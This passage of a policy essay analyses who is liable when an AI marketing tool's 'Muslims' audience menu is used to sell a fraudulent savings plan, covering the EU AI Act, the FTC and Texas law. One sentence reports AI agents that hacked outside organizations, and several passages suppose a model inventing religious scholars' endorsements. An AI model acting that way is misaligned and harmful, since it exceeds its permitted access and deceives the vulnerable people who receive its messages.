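The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must still be material. Losing €4,000 in savings should easily qualify. If the client had instead overcharged 100,000 people by €5 each for a falsely certified "halal" product, it would have taken €500,000 but probably not breached Article 5. Article 5 would also be hard to apply to a misleading political message, because someone who votes differently because of a lie has not obviously suffered any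 of the four kinds of harm. The EU's separate law on political advertising is likely to matter more there.

### Whether Muslims count as a vulnerable group

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are easier to exploit because they are young or old, have a disability, or are in "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but it does not require a deceptive technique or proof that the system impaired an informed decision. It would therefore be easier to apply to the savings plan, if Muslims in Germany count as being in a "specific social or economic situation".

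The article does not mention religion or ethnicity, but the recital gives "persons living in extreme poverty, ethnic or religious minorities" as examples, and the guidelines repeat them. This is good evidence that legislators wanted to include such minorities. But a recital can help a court interpret an article, not add to it, and under the guidelines the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high.

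It is also unclear whether belonging to a minority is enough to qualify for protection. The guidelines require a person's susceptibility to result from belonging to the group, and they describe disadvantaged people as having fewer resources and less digital literacy. That description fits a newly arrived refugee much better than a Muslim tax lawyer in Munich. Yet both might struggle to find an interest-free savings plan at an ordinary bank, and the client is exploiting that difficulty. This seems the best argument for protecting both, since the difficulty comes from belonging to a religious minority rather than from being poor.

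On this reading, the same menu entry could have different legal consequences in different countries. Catholics are a minority in Sweden but not in Poland, so a scheme aimed at Polish Catholics would presumably be prohibited only if it violated the first ban.

*Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) criticizes the phrase "social or economic situation" as too vague, because companies must be able to predict what the ban covers. The article argues that the phrase should also cover political and linguistic minorities, migrants and LGBT people, and notes that it seems to omit gamblers, employees and victims of gender-based violence. The guidelines partly fill this gap by allowing authorities to use the first ban when a manipulative technique exploits the weaknesses of some other group.

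The software company could not avoid responsibility just by renaming "Muslims" as "people interested in Ramadan recipes". The guidelines distinguish a system that is accidentally biased from one that targets a close proxy, such as postal codes that track a protected trait. They exclude broad variables, such as a person's brand of phone.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The software company is a deployer in the AI industry's sense, but the Act uses the word more narrowly. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The software company is therefore probably a provider and the client a deployer. The model maker is also a provider, at least if it supplies a complete system rather than a bare model.

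A deployer must not use AI in a prohibited way or bypass the provider's safeguards. The client has plainly broken the first duty if the savings messages meet the Act's conditions.

A provider must not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. The European Commission expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid prohibited uses in their contracts. The software company should have foreseen this misuse, because swindlers have long exploited the trust within religious and ethnic communities (affinity fraud), and a religion menu in a marketing tool makes this easier. It could have taken the modest precaution of checking that clients who sell financial products have a license.

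The model maker is further from the fraud and may not know that the menu exists. The guidelines do not call for a provider to monitor everything its customers do, but they do call for it to act once it learns of a specific misuse. If a victim reported the savings messages to the model maker in March and the client was still sending them in June, ignorance would no longer be a good defense.

Which regulator is responsible depends on who built the product. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. The software company would therefore answer to a national authority. If the model maker had sold the same menu itself, it would answer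 to the AI Office.

Enforcement of the bans began only on August 2, 2026, and many countries were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities the Act requires by mid-June, and six had named none. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the arrangement "highly fragmented".

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones (Bureau of AI, *EU AI Act Fines*). If the software company is small and has a turnover of €20 million, it could pay at most €1.4 million, less than the €2 million the savers lost. A model maker with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million. It would be unlikely to pay anything close to that, because authorities must also weigh how responsible a company was, what precautions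 it took and whether it acted deliberately.

Nobody appears to have paid a fine under Article 5 yet. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* found no formal enforcement of the bans by about midyear, and on November 30 the Bureau of AI was still advising readers to distrust reports of fines that do not cite an official record. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act's first enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organizations. That test will probably do little to clarify how the Act applies to religious menus.

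A fine would not repay the savers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. The savers would have to sue under national law for fraud or misleading advertising, and the company most clearly liable is also the most likely to have disappeared.

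### The FTC and a menu item for fake reviews

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. If the client had sold its plan to American Muslims, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could have used its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it, much as the European guidelines do. The client would fail this test even if the model had invented the scholars, because advertisers are responsible for checking their own claims.

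A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so the €5 overcharge could count here even though it would probably escape the European ban. The software company could fairly argue that its menu benefits honest advertisers. That argument would be weaker as a defense of its failure to check who its clients were, because skipping those checks benefits hardly anyone except dishonest clients.

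The FTC has also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible for a menu item. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose menu of text types included "Testimonial & Review". In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, because the tool filled reviews with details the user never supplied. Some customers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review option.

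Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the tool had lawful uses and that the complaint identified no false review that anyone had posted. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That December, the FTC withdrew the order against Rytr, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

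The software company's position is worse than Rytr's in that there are 500 real victims, but better in that a "Muslims" button has many honest uses. A button for writing customer reviews lends itself to use by people who are not customers. The FTC under its present leadership would probably pursue the client and leave the two AI companies alone unless they had known about the fraud.

The FTC's power is mostly limited to commerce, so it would be little help against a campaign that lied to Muslims about a candidate.

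### Proof of intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Cheating people out of their savings is not on that list, so the Texas ban on manipulation would not cover the example.

The law also bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, which can be a religious or ethnic group. This provision would matter more if the client sold loans, because American courts have treated predatory lending aimed at minorities as illegal discrimination. The state would still have to prove the client's intent, and an unequal effect does not prove it by itself. Picking "Muslims" from a menu is some evidence of intent, but an honest Islamic lender would have picked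 the same option.

Intent would be very hard to prove against the software company or the model maker, because both wanted to sell a useful tool. The Texas law also protects a defendant when somebody else misuses its system. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties can reach $200,000 for each violation that cannot be fixed.

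The Texas approach reasonably protects companies from punishment for inventing a tool that a criminal later abuses, but it gives them little reason to look for abuse. A company that tests its religion menu and discovers how well it works for fraud has created evidence of what it knew, although the law reduces this risk by protecting companies that find violations through their own testing. European authorities can ask the simpler question of whether the company should have foreseen the harm.

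Congress may yet override some state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as covering state laws on AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

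At the end of September, Congress still seemed unlikely to act before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard. A federal law that overrode only state rules on AI development might protect the model maker from Texas law while leaving the client exposed. The software company's position would depend on whether adding a menu counts as developing AI or as using it.

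### When a chatbot's design is a defect

Victims can also sue, and in 2025 an American court let one such case over a chatbot's design proceed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. She argued that the app was defective because, among other things, it did not verify users' ages and its characters presented themselves as real people. The app's maker, Character Technologies, had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

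Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in Garcia v. Character Technologies. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law where the claims arose from its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The case also named Google, which Garcia alleged had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. Conway let proceed the claim that this made Google liable as the maker of a component. Her ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury determined whether the design was defective or caused the death.

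Conway's distinction between design and ideas resembles the one between menus and comment boxes in the Roommates.com case. The audience menu and the lack of any check on who can use it are part of the tool's design, while what a message says about scholars looks more like an expressed idea. The component argument could apply to the model maker if its engineers had helped build the menu, but a maker that only sells the same access to every customer has done much less than Google allegedly did.

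The savers would still have trouble recovering their losses, because American product liability law, like the European directive, mainly covers injury and damaged property. Garcia's theory better fits misuse that leads to injury, such as someone using a menu to sell a fake cure to elderly churchgoers who then stop taking their medicine.

### Maker, software company or client

Many people would blame the client first, because it knew the plan was a fraud, chose the victims and kept their money. No other party acted as badly. But holding the client responsible works only if someone can find it and it can pay, and people who run such schemes usually don't plan to be found or to be able to pay. The case against the client is also weaker if it really did type only "sell this to Muslims". It would still be a swindler, because it knew savers could not withdraw their money, but the model would have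 supplied the most persuasive lie in the message.

The case for holding the software company responsible is that it chose to put a religion menu in a marketing tool, and it was the only party that could see both the audience and the client. It could have asked for a license, or had an employee read the first few messages about money. Holding it responsible would prevent more fraud per euro than pursuing either of the other parties. A small company can take both precautions and still be fooled by a forged license, so it should be judged by whether it took sensible precautions.

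One could hold the model maker responsible because it made the manipulation possible, and because one change to its model would protect people in every product built on it. It also usually has the most money. But it did not write this menu, and Islamic banks and vaccination campaigns use the same ability to address Muslims. If the maker had to pay for every fraud, it might well stop its model from writing for religious minorities, and honest organizations that serve them would lose a useful tool. It would be fairer to hold the maker responsible for what the model adds. A model should not invent a religious endorsement for a financial product, whichever audience the client has picked.

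The answer can change with a few further facts:

| Additional fact | Whose responsibility grows |
|---|---|
| The client typed the false claims itself | The client's |
| The model invented the scholars' approval | The model maker's, and the software company's if it never tested for this |
| The software company advertised the menu to sellers of savings plans | The software company's, as when Facebook promoted its targeting tools to housing businesses |
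| The software company turned off a safeguard in the model | The software company's |
| The model maker's staff helped design the menu | The model maker's |
| One of the AI companies ignored a complaint | That company's |

More than one party can be held responsible. European authorities can fine a provider and a deployer separately for their own failures, and a court can find that several companies contributed to the same loss. In practice, it is hard to establish which of the facts in the table are true, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

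### Registers, reasons, audits, logs and appeals

With a public register of the groups that each product lets customers choose, journalists could have found the "Muslims" option without buying an account, and Muslim organizations could have asked the software company what it was for. But the register would not have revealed the fraud, since the option looks the same when an honest bank uses it. It would also miss groups that users type in or that a system infers. A public archive of the messages, like the one Facebook agreed to for housing ads in 2019, would be more useful, at least for ads about money, housing, jobs and politics.

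A company could also be required to write down why it offers each group. This takes little effort, and it might have made someone at the software company ask whether sellers of savings plans needed a religion menu. But every company might copy the same sentence about "helping businesses reach diverse communities". A more useful document would name the likely misuses and describe what the company did about them. In Texas, such a document could also help show what a company intended, so its lawyers might prefer it to be vague.

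Outside auditors could test the tool by posing as clients, as ProPublica did when it bought housing ads that excluded Black users. They could request the same dishonest savings message for each group on the menu and compare how often the model refused or invented an endorsement. An audit that relies only on the company's own data is weaker. The draft federal bill would require audits twice a year, but only of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times. A small company that adds a religion menu to one of those companies' models would not be covered, even though adding the menu is the riskier choice.

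Logs would be the best way to establish who was responsible for a fraud. A record of the client's instructions, the option it picked, the model's draft and the client's edits would show who wrote the lie. Without that record, the client can blame the model while the two AI companies blame the client. Logs also create a privacy problem, because a list of everyone who got the messages is close to a list of Muslims, and European data law restricts records of people's religion. The software company could keep the instructions and drafts for a few years and let the client hold the list of recipients, but then no one could warn the victims if the client disappeared with the list.

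The groups on the menu could also have a right to appeal. Muslim organizations would probably recognize a false claim about a scholar's approval faster than the software company's staff. But giving one organization a veto would be a mistake, because that organization might use it against a smaller branch of the faith or against former Muslims who want to address their old community. A better rule would let anyone complain and require the company to answer with reasons by a deadline. The AI Act already lets anyone who suspects a violation complain to a national authority, but a saver can't complain about an AI tool picking out Muslims until he realizes it has happened. A line at the bottom of the message would tell him that the sender chose a Muslim audience and used AI to write to it.
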